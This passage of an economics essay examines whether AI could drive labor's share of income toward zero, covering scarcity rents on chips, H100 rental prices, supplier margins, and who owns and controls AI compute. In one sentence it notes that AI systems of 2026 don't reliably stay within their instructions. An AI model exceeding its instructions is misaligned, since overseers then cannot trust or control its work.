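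Trammell and Patel expect inequality to be worse, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and ordinary houses aren't used to make chips or robots. Company shares should gain value instead, and their ownership is much more concentrated. The wealthiest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for stock ownership by assuming equal holdings within each group, so the true figure is probably higher. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

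Differences in saving then compound. Suppose two heirs each have a million dollars in an economy where capital earns 10 percent a year. If one reinvests 80 percent of the income and the other 40 percent, after 50 years the first has about $47 million and the second about $7 million. Today the second heir's children could make up some of the difference by working, but they couldn't if wages were a negligible part of income. Poor countries have narrowed the gap with rich ones largely by putting underused labor to work with imported machines, and Trammell and Patel expect them to lose this way of catching up for the same reason.

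The rich also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they have better access to private markets. In the United States, private firms held 8 percent of corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Much of a young technology company's value lies in knowledge it keeps secret. Large funds can pay experts to judge what that knowledge is worth and small investors can't, so the company raises its money from large funds. Anthropic, for example, was already a very large business by the time it filed for its stock market listing, and most of the gains from its growth had gone to founders, employees and private investors.

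Trammell and Patel admit that AI could narrow this difference by making it easier to value such companies or to pool small savings. Their conclusion that only heavy taxes on capital could stop the spiral raises its own problems. Their figures also describe capital in general, and ownership of compute could be more or less concentrated.

### Does the labor share have to reach zero?

The labor share could fall a long way and then stop. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labor and push up the capital share, but he objects to concluding that the share will therefore reach 100 percent. He thinks Trammell and Patel overlook the possibility that it rises to perhaps 60 or 70 percent and settles there.

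Albrecht sees two ways for the labor share to reach zero. In the first, capital and labor are perfect substitutes, and labor becomes worthless however much capital there is. In Restrepo's model, however, people still earn the value of the compute their work saves, even though AI can replace them perfectly in every task. When compute is scarce, that can be half of all income, as in the first row of the table. Even with perfect substitutes, it takes a great deal of capital to make the labor share negligible.

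So nearly everything depends on Albrecht's second way, in which capital grows without limit. Investors will keep adding capital only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and pay them for waiting. Albrecht thinks the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better chips come out. If investors also want 3 percent for waiting, a new chip has to earn 33 percent of its price every year. Capital grows forever only if its return stays above that required rate no matter how much capital there is, and the fast progress that makes AI a good substitute for labor also makes the required rate high.

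The point about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, though. Chips lose value largely because the same computation gets cheaper. Suppose a chip costs 100 this year and an equally good one costs 75 next year. The second buyer needs to earn only about 25 a year from it, compared with 33 for the first buyer. If a unit of compute still yields the same output, as in Restrepo's limit, the investment is more attractive than before. Rapid obsolescence hurts whoever bought last year's chips, but it doesn't stop the total from growing.

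It does mean owners keep less than the table suggests. If they spent three quarters of their 9,900 replacing old chips, they would have 2,475 left, and labor's share of the remaining income would be about 4 percent instead of 1.

Albrecht's other reason is stronger. If production needs land, energy or anything else that can't keep pace, the return on extra capital eventually falls below the hurdle and accumulation stops. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that compute grows without limit, whether or not anyone profits from building it. Thompson and colleagues make the same criticism and add that improvement in chip performance per dollar has slowed over recent decades. They also cite a 2024 estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that human labor would stay cheaper for decades in many tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Halving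 is much slower than the 13-fold yearly fall in costs that Epoch AI measured.

### Work that stays a bottleneck

People would also keep a large share of income if some essential work needed them. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the gains from automation end up as higher wages because investors respond to higher productivity by supplying more capital, but nobody can quickly supply more workers. That was a fair description of computers in offices, but it holds only while compute can't supply the labor itself.

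*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that people will still do the work of checking. It argues, against Restrepo, that an economy will fill up with output that looks useful but isn't if it lets AI agents multiply without enough human oversight. People would have to set the goals, verify the results and bear the liability, so they "will indeed be missed".

This is a serious worry about the AI systems of 2026, which don't reliably stay within their instructions. But it challenges step 1 of the argument more than step 6. If AI did what its operators wanted and reported truthfully on it, most checking would be one more job that takes a finite amount of compute. Liability is different, because the law can require a human signature whatever AI can do. That signature might not earn much, though, because so many people could sign.

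New kinds of work might also keep income going to labor. When machines took over tasks in the past, people found new ones. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the labor share settles at about 60 percent if new human tasks fully balance automation, and at about 40 percent if there are none. People do the new tasks by assumption in the simulation, but AI that can do nearly all paid work could presumably do most new work too, as soon as it appears.

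### Would people keep paying for people?

The best argument for a lasting labor share is that even if AI can do everything, customers will still pay for some goods partly because a person is involved. Economists call these goods human-intrinsic. A concert is one example, because the audience pays to see people perform as well as to hear the music.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares the coming change to the decline of farming. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. Food became cheap, but people could only eat so much, so they spent their extra income elsewhere. He cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, Imas expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, including teaching,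 care, hospitality and craftwork.

In an experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to the value of an AI-made one. Imas also notes that Starbucks reversed some of its automation and hired more baristas after deciding that customers cared about hospitality. These examples establish that the preference exists, but not how much of a vastly richer economy it would support. Imas accepts that the labor share may well fall, and claims only that it will stay substantial.

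Trammell gives a more striking version of the argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he ends up rejecting it. Let K be the amount of machine-made goods a person has, L the amount of human-intrinsic goods, and suppose their well-being is

*u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))*

In this example, a person can gain up to 10 points of well-being from machine-made goods but at most 1 from human-intrinsic ones. Prices reflect how much well-being one more unit of each good would add. With one unit of each, 9 percent of spending goes to labor. That share rises to 52 percent with five units of machine-made goods and 99 percent with ten, because another machine-made good adds less and less well-being while the supply of human hours stays the same.

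Restrepo's model can't produce this result because he assumes constant returns. As Thompson and colleagues point out, his formula for output also represents what people want. Constant returns then imply that people who become ten times richer keep buying the same mix of things, but the history of farming shows that they don't. In his slides, Restrepo responds on arts and sports that cultures can change what they value, and that an American football star like Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. He adds that even if everyone came to value some art without limit, only a few artists would have growing wages.

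Trammell still expects a low labor share, for reasons that don't depend on constant returns. Human performers will stay scarce, but so will beaches and patented products. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP, while mining alone is 1.2 percent. Some machine-made goods may also keep their value however many there are. An army needs more weapons if its enemy has more, and people may never feel they have enough extra years of life.

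He also points out that enjoying human work takes time. Today a hired worker mostly saves the customer time, but someone who hires a person purely for the human touch has to be there to experience it. If the alternative is entertainment far better than any we know, many people might skip a concert by human musicians even if it were free. Both this argument and the opposing one are speculation about the tastes of people much richer than us.

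The argument about compute matters even if the labor share never reaches zero. Forethought notes that if the share settled below 5 percent, or went mostly to a few top entertainers, influence over the future would be about as concentrated as if labor earned nothing.

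## Would compute stay scarce, or would income pass to something else?

Even if the economy can't run without compute, the owners of compute could earn only a normal return, meaning the return that investors could get elsewhere. Everybody needs salt, for example, but if salt makers earned unusual profits, other firms would start producing salt, and the price would fall until it covered only the cost of production and a normal return.

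Suppose it costs $3,000 a year to supply one chip, including electricity, the chip's loss of value and a normal return on the money invested. If chips are so scarce that customers will pay $8,000 a year, the owner gets an extra $5,000. That extra is a scarcity rent, the part of an asset's income above the cost of supplying it. It gives other people a reason to supply more chips, and as they do, the price falls toward $3,000. Step 4 of the argument holds only if something prevents that fall.

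Losing the scarcity rent wouldn't bring wages back. In Restrepo's model, compute is abundant and its owners still get most of the income. Scarcity does affect who can join them. If anyone can add chips at cost, a person who starts investing in 2040 earns the same return as one who started in 2026. If chips stay scarce, early owners have an advantage because latecomers have to buy from them at a price that already includes the rent. In both cases, people with no savings and no wages can't invest.

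### When compute keeps its rent

*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* works out both possibilities in a model with three goods: one that AI makes ever more cheaply, one in fixed supply, such as land in good locations, and one that stands for everything else. A person's access to the fixed good follows from what they own:

*share of the fixed good = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the fixed asset*

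The weight δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and increases with how much people want the fixed good relative to everything else. Purchasing power is what someone has left after paying for AI-made goods. It includes rent from any compute they own, but not rent from the fixed asset.

Suppose δ is one half. Ann has 70 percent of the purchasing power and 30 percent of the land, and Ben has the rest of both, so each gets half of the fixed good. Dividing the land equally would give Ann 60 percent of the good and Ben 40, which makes access less equal. If Ann had started with 70 percent of both purchasing power and land, the same division would have cut her share of the good from 70 percent to 60. The effect of spreading ownership of one asset, including compute, therefore depends on who owns the others.

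How much compute ownership counts in this formula depends on the rent it earns, and here the model has two cases.

- In the first, the stock of chips is fixed and so is the demand for AI-made goods. Technology improves until the same chips meet that demand with hardly any other inputs. Compute gets a constant 35 percent of what people spend on these goods, but the spending itself shrinks toward nothing. The rent falls from 64.28 to 0.00000378.
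- In the second, the chips put a hard limit on how much AI can produce, and people want more than that. Customers bid up the price until demand fits the limit. Better technology lowers the other costs, but the price depends on what customers will pay, so the owners of compute keep the difference. Their rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53, in an economy whose other resources total 1,000.

Compute keeps earning rent as long as customers would buy more AI work than the chips can do. Owning another 1 percent of all compute gets the owner practically no more of the fixed good in the first case and about 0.3 percent more in the second.

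These results come from a simulation with invented inputs. The author discloses that generative AI helped extensively with the algebra and that the proofs still need a final check by hand, although the steps behind these two cases are short and fairly standard. The bigger limitation for step 4 is that a high rent doesn't lead anyone in the model to build more chips. Whether the second case can last in the real world depends on whether high rents would lead people to build more.

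The model also implies that cheaper AI shifts income to owners of the fixed asset, such as land, only if total spending on AI-made goods falls. Suppose the economy's resources are 1,000, compute earns no rent, and people spend 400 on AI-made goods. In the simplest version of the model, the fixed asset earns the remaining 600. If the cost of AI-made goods then halves and people buy the same amount, they spend only 200, and the fixed asset's rent rises to 800. If they buy twice as much, the rent stays at 600, and if they buy three times as much, it falls to 400.

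### What happened to the rent on an H100

The rental price of an H100 is the closest thing to a test of whether compute stays scarce. It peaked at almost $8 an hour in early 2024, when AI companies were competing for very few chips, and had fallen 60 to 70 percent by early 2026, according to Barkr, which publishes an index of chip prices. A scarcity rent should fall like this as supply catches up.

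Rental prices then rose again in 2026, although most observers in late 2025 had expected them to keep falling steeply as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. The price of renting an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, according to the index quoted in 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, which rents out chips, raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1.

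The size of the rise is uncertain. Two reports on data published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz give different figures for the H100 since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35 percent, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54 percent. Both report that even the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did at the start of the year.

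Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet that the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Demand grew faster than supply, probably because cheaper and better AI made more jobs worth giving to it. This looks like the model's second case. But the first two years of the same price series looked like the opposite, so it would be rash to project either trend into an economy where AI does all the work.

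The owner of a chip doesn't always collect the scarcity rent, either. Customers who signed fixed-price contracts when chips were cheap now pay less than the market price, and they keep the difference until their contracts run out.

### Chip factories and memory

Compute owners buy their chips from companies that are hard to replace. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). This means that roughly $75 of every $100 a buyer pays Nvidia is left after production costs, though Nvidia also has to fund its research from that money.

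Nvidia's suppliers are doing just as well. SK hynix (2026), which makes the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, reported an operating margin of 80 percent after all running costs for the third quarter, up from 47 percent a year earlier (SK hynix 2025). The margin at TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's processors, rose from 50.6 to 58.7 percent over the same year, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*. These margins are partly scarcity rent and partly a reward for past research and skill that others lack, but skill alone can't explain SK hynix's jump in a single year. Suppliers have evidently collected a good part of the rent before the buyer uses the chip.

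The rent also shifts between companies in the supply chain. SemiAnalysis estimates that memory prices rose sixfold within a year. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on orders it had already accepted, and expects its gross margin to dip to 71 or 72 percent before it introduces new prices.

How long the suppliers can keep this up depends on how fast they and their competitors can build:

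- SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. It has an interest in saying so, but its customers seem to agree. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars* (2026) reports that 14 major customers have signed supply agreements of up to five years, and that signed contracts and current negotiations together cover almost everything the company can make until 2029.
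- TSMC plans 13 advanced plants in Taiwan and five or six elsewhere over the next few years. Its chairman said that customers keep raising their orders and that he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, as reported by 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.
- An additional TSMC plant for 3-nanometer chips, an advanced type, should start production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

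This suggests that supply does respond, but it takes years. The high margins are funding new factories, which should eventually reduce those margins. Labor-replacing AI could help build factories faster, but it would also greatly increase the demand for chips. Nobody can tell from today's margins which effect would be stronger.

Even if the rent passes from chips to their components, it may reach the same people, because a company that profits from one bottleneck can buy into the next. Cloud companies are among the customers locking in memory supplies for years ahead. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip manufacturing project, Terafab, and are negotiating with TSMC about it. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It has also signed deals that give it a share of what some cloud companies earn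 from renting out its chips.

### Electricity and grid connections

Chips need power, and SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, calls power infrastructure a key constraint because building grids takes longer than filling data centers. If power remained a key constraint, the rent from compute could pass to whoever controls the grid connection.

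A site with a fixed supply of one megawatt might earn $10 million a year with old chips and $25 million with new ones, which do more computation with the same electricity. If new chips are plentiful but power is scarce, chip owners will compete for the site, and its owner can charge them most of what the chips earn beyond their cost. A site can also outlast many generations of chips. Nvidia is providing $105 billion in credit support for a data center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases.

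However, people can increase the supply of electricity, unlike that of land, by building power stations and transmission lines. This rent should therefore last only as long as construction and permits delay them. A government that refuses the permits could make the rent last much longer.

### Land and raw materials

Land is the best candidate for a permanent scarcity rent because nobody can make more of it. Natural resources account for only about 5 percent of income today, but that share could change a lot if everything else became abundant.

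The outcome depends on how easily producers can substitute other inputs for resources, which the elasticity of substitution measures here too. Suppose resources initially earn 5 percent of income, and their supply stays fixed while all other inputs grow tenfold. With a constant elasticity of 2, the resource share falls to less than 2 percent. With an elasticity of 1, it stays at 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to about 34 percent, and to about 84 percent after hundredfold growth. In that last case, landlords and mine owners would collect most of the income and compute owners would have little left.

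No one knows which elasticity would apply to an economy run by AI. AI might find substitutes for rare materials or ways to use poorer ores, which would raise the elasticity. Space on the Earth's surface is harder to replace, but data centers and factories don't need much of it. Resources' current 5 percent share is therefore weak evidence that they will stay unimportant, but the economy would have to grow a lot before their share could overtake compute's.

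### Robots

If AI learns to do physical work before there are enough robots, owners of robots will earn a scarcity rent and some chips will sit idle or do office work. The robot shortage should be temporary, since factories can make robots out of fairly ordinary materials and robots can work in those factories. Robots also need chips, so a large robot industry could keep compute scarce by competing with data centers for the same parts. SK hynix expects robotics and self-driving cars to become a major source of demand for its memory.

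### The best models and algorithms

The model that runs on the chips could also be the scarce input. Suppose a customer would pay $10 for a task, and the compute it takes costs $2 to supply.

- If only one company has a model that can do the task, and chips are plentiful, that company can charge nearly $10 and rent the compute for $2. It keeps almost $8.
- If anyone can download an equally good model and chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price down to $2. The customer gets the $8.
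- If anyone can download the model but chips are scarce, customers bid against each other for the chips. The price goes back up toward $10, and the chip owner gets the $8.

Step 6 of the argument describes the third situation, but the AI industry in 2026 showed signs of being partly in the first. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and SemiAnalysis argues that value is moving from hardware to the companies that make the best models. SemiAnalysis reports that its own spending on Anthropic's Claude reached a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, and it considers the money well spent. But chip rents were rising too, so model makers and chip owners could both charge more.

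Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make it hard for a model maker to keep its advantage. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that the best of them, such as DeepSeek's, were not too far behind in quality. If the lag were a year, the leading company could charge a premium for a new ability for about that long. After that, anyone with chips could offer the same ability, and the company would need a better model to keep charging more. But open-weight models don't help people who have no chips, and they make chips more valuable to those who have them.

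The price of a fixed ability also falls quickly without a free copy. Epoch AI measured a 13-fold fall per year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which need less compute for the same result. If customers wanted only that fixed amount of work, the compute rent would collapse, as in the model's first case. Total spending would stay constant only if customers bought 13 times as much work each year as the year before, or moved on to harder tasks.

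So far they have done so. Use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, climbed sharply after the spring of 2026, though it covers only part of the market. Demand for AI work may have a limit, but it would be odd to reach it before AI can do most paid jobs.

### Chips lose their value

Unlike landowners, owners of compute can't count on keeping their share if they do nothing, because chips wear out and better ones replace them, using less electricity for the same computation. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an old chip becomes worthless, even if it still works, once its power and cooling cost more than its output sells for. A data center that is short of power may replace it sooner, to free the electricity for a newer chip.

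How quickly this happens is disputed. Large technology companies assume their servers last five or six years, and Amazon cut its assumption from six to five for some servers in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The investor Jim Chanos, quoted on DSHR's Blog (2025), argued that if Meta's AI chips last only two to three years, most of its reported profits are overstated. Such worries helped push down AI stocks late that year, Fortune (2025) reported.

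Rents in 2026 are evidence against the shortest estimates of how long chips stay useful. If a chip loses value evenly over six years, one that cost $30,000 loses $5,000 a year, and its rent should fall too. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every chip it tracked were at least 9 percent higher than this schedule implies. But the shortage is keeping old chips in use. If supply caught up with demand, owners would probably retire the oldest chips first, because they use the most power for the same work.

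Even a chip that never breaks makes up a shrinking share of the world's compute as the total grows. If a company owns 20 of the world's 100 units and stops buying while the world's stock doubles every year, its share falls from 20% to 10% after one year.

| Years after stopping | World's compute | Company's compute | Company's share | Purchases that year to stay at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
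| 1 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 80 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 20 | 1.25% | 160 |

If the rent per unit stayed the same, the company's income wouldn't fall over these four years, but the company would control a far smaller share of the world's AI labor. If the stock tripled every year, as it did in 2025, the company's share would fall to 2.2 percent in two years.

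Staying at 20 percent is expensive. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective a year, so the same compute costs 77 percent of what it did the year before. To double its fleet, a company therefore has to spend 77 percent of what the existing fleet would have cost a year earlier. Because its purchases double every year, its spending has to grow by 54 percent a year. Unless each chip earns more than three quarters of its price annually after running costs, the company needs money from somewhere else. Epoch AI finds that capital spending already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, and Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centers.

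This makes the current owners less secure than landowners or oil states, because a lender who loses confidence can end their dominance within a few years. It also favors companies that have a large income from other businesses or that investors already trust.

But this fast growth can't continue indefinitely. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output, and Epoch AI thinks it can keep growing at the recent pace only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy. If the world's stock of compute grew by 10 percent a year instead of doubling, the company that stopped buying would still have about 18 percent after one year. To keep its 20 percent, it would only have to replace worn-out chips and expand its fleet by a tenth, which it could probably pay for out of ordinary rents. A company that is ahead when growth slows will therefore find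 it much easier to stay ahead.

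## Who owns and who uses AI compute now?

A few owners hold most of the world's AI compute, as step 5 of the argument claims. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 percent of it in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. People in the industry call these five companies hyperscalers because they own the largest fleets of data centers.

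Google is well ahead of the others, with about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that an H100-equivalent costs Google less than $1 an hour, while companies renting Nvidia chips on long contracts paid $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Google therefore avoids part of the scarcity rent that its rivals pay Nvidia.

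The remaining 29 percent belongs mostly to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to Chinese firms (just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips), and to SpaceX. Governments own little of the compute. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of those chips too.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

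Most owners don't publish how many chips they have, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales:

1. It estimates how many chips each chipmaker has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices.
2. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, tells investors how much of its data center revenue comes from its biggest customers. The answer has usually been about half.
3. Financial analysts divide that half among the customers. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, which is about 21 percent of its data center revenue.
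4. Epoch AI compares the result with each company's capital spending. The analysts gave Meta about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget in the middle of an AI boom. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.
5. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to Google and Amazon.

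These estimates involve a good deal of judgment. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and only one analyst firm had published an estimate for Oracle. Nvidia's wording also varies: "large cloud providers" seems to exclude Meta, while "hyperscalers" includes it, a difference of roughly ten percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for most of the 90 percent intervals for chip numbers, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The five companies' combined share is probably more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's statements limit how far off the total can be.

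Epoch AI's newsletter gave a lower figure for the same five companies, "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. A mistake that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15 probably explains the difference. It had counted some of Oracle's chips under both Oracle and "Other", which added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total. If the correct total was 20 million, the five companies' 71 percent share was about 14.2 million, which is 68 percent of the inflated total of 21 million, or about two-thirds.

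By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI hadn't published the five companies' share for any later quarter, and other evidence is mixed on whether it has risen or fallen. Nvidia said that its other customers grew faster than the hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Google may no longer own some of those TPUs, because Anthropic planned to buy a large number in 2026.

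Estimates of each company's share also depend on the unit of measurement. H100-equivalents measure how many operations a chip can theoretically perform, but running AI agents also takes fast memory and fast connections between chips. Li's newer index accounts for these and rates Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips higher. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article about the index, reports that Blackwell chips made up half of the world's capacity in mid-2026 when measured in H100-equivalents and 73 percent when measured by the index. Google's share, which comes mainly from its own chips, would probably be smaller on this index. But the index is also theoretical. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, one Blackwell system delivered only about half of the predicted output.

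### Who uses it

The companies best known for AI own only some of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
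| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of them rented. All five developers together used about 6.1 million. Companies had bought some 20 million by then, but chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers therefore used between 38 and 51 percent of the working stock, and Epoch AI thinks the share was probably less than half.

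The figure for OpenAI is the most trustworthy. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips based on the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives almost the same figure, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, who had reasons to welcome a low number for a competitor. The memo put Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

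Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its fleet. It starts with 3.4 million working H100-equivalents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that about half of its AI compute serves Google Cloud, which sells computing to other companies. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35 percent of the cloud half, because businesses buy access to them there, and for 57 percent of the internal half. Those assumptions give DeepMind's models 46 percent of the fleet, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

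Under the same assumptions, Google's other cloud customers, including Anthropic, have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Google uses another 0.7 million for internal work that has little to do with leading AI models, much of it probably choosing which ads and videos people see. Meta, which has no cloud business, uses roughly half of its 1.7 million working H100-equivalents to recommend posts and ads and to run other parts of its core business. Together, the two companies devote about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around a tenth of the world's working stock, to such uses. This compute earns a lot of money without replacing many workers, but its owners could move it to AI labor if that were more profitable.

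It isn't always clear who should count as the user, either. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centers and sells access to them. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of that revenue, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Epoch AI doesn't count the compute Microsoft uses for this as OpenAI's, though that compute could be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to its models and counts all the revenue as its own, so Epoch AI includes that compute in Anthropic's total.

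The use of AI compute could soon be more concentrated than its ownership. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples, which gives them about 36 percent after two years and more than 80 percent after five. Epoch AI also explains that such growth would be hard to keep up, because once two companies use nearly all the compute, they can't grow faster than chip production does. Still, a country could have five or more large owners of compute but only two large employers of AI labor, and those two would direct the work, as the lease between SpaceX and Anthropic shows.

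### The people behind the companies

The people who eventually receive a company's income may not be the people who decide what it does. Cash-flow rights entitle their holder to a share of the company's profits. Control is the power to choose its directors and, through them, its policies.

Founders can raise money without losing control by selling shares that carry fewer votes than their own. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and the public owns 87 with one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 percent, but gets only 13 percent of the profits. Mark Zuckerberg was in roughly this position at Meta in 2025. Larry Page and Sergey Brin used the same method to keep slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet with little more than a tenth of its shares.

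Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin can do the same at Google if they agree with each other. The three men are entitled to only about an eighth of the two companies' profits, equivalent to the income from about 4 percent of the world's compute. Control of compute is thus far more concentrated than the income from it, and step 7 of the argument, about power, depends more on control.

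Control is less concentrated at the other three hyperscalers. Larry Ellison owns about 40 percent of Oracle, and although his shares carry no extra votes, a stake that large is usually enough to decide a shareholder vote. Jeff Bezos owns around a tenth of Amazon. Microsoft has no dominant shareholder, and its largest are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, whose index funds buy shares in every large company.

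Index funds separate income from control in a different way. A teacher with retirement savings in such a fund receives a small part of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from their chips. The fund manager, which earns only a fee, usually casts the votes that come with the shares. Savers accept this because fees are low and one person's votes would make no difference. Many millions of people own some of the world's compute through funds and pensions, but most own very little because the richest households hold most of the stock.

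Lenders and outside investors also have claims on compute. Epoch AI calls its definition of ownership informal because technology companies own some data centers jointly with outside investors, and other data centers are collateral for loans. Meta's planned Hyperion site, for example, will have joint owners. Outside finance is likely to become more important. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

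Suppose a data center cost $10 billion, of which the owner borrowed $7 billion at 7 percent interest. The lenders receive $490 million a year whether the center earns $1 billion or $3 billion, and they have no say in how the owner runs it. If rents collapse and the owner stops paying, they can take over the site. Lenders therefore gain control mainly when compute turns out to be worth less than people expected. In the argument's scenario, where compute earns enormous rents, borrowers would pay their debts easily and shareholders would keep the extra income and the votes.

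### How much labor could the stock do?

Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and about 31 million by mid-2026. Two calculations give the second figure. The first starts from the roughly 12 million bought by mid-2025, a total that grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months. The second starts from the roughly 4 million bought in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year, which implies another 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.3 million in the second. The same trend would bring the total close to 40 million by the end of September.

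*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure that some 60 giant data centers represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of 44 million, which doesn't fit the lower figure of 31 million. The 31 million looks safer, because the 60 data centers include sites still under construction and the comparison may therefore mix planned chips with installed ones.

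One way to estimate how much labor this compute could supply is to compare chips with brains. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so the current stock of 31 million H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10²². Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would make the stock equivalent to between 62,000 and 6.2 million brains. An older version of this calculation used 15 million H100-equivalents at 10¹⁵ operations a second each and got 15,000 to 1.5 million brains. The new result is about four times higher because the stock has since doubled, and counting 8-bit operations instead of more precise 16-bit ones doubles the result again.

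Restrepo's figure for all the world's computers is therefore now far too low. On his brain estimates, humanity would still have at least 1,300 times the capacity of the AI chips, but no longer 80,000 times.

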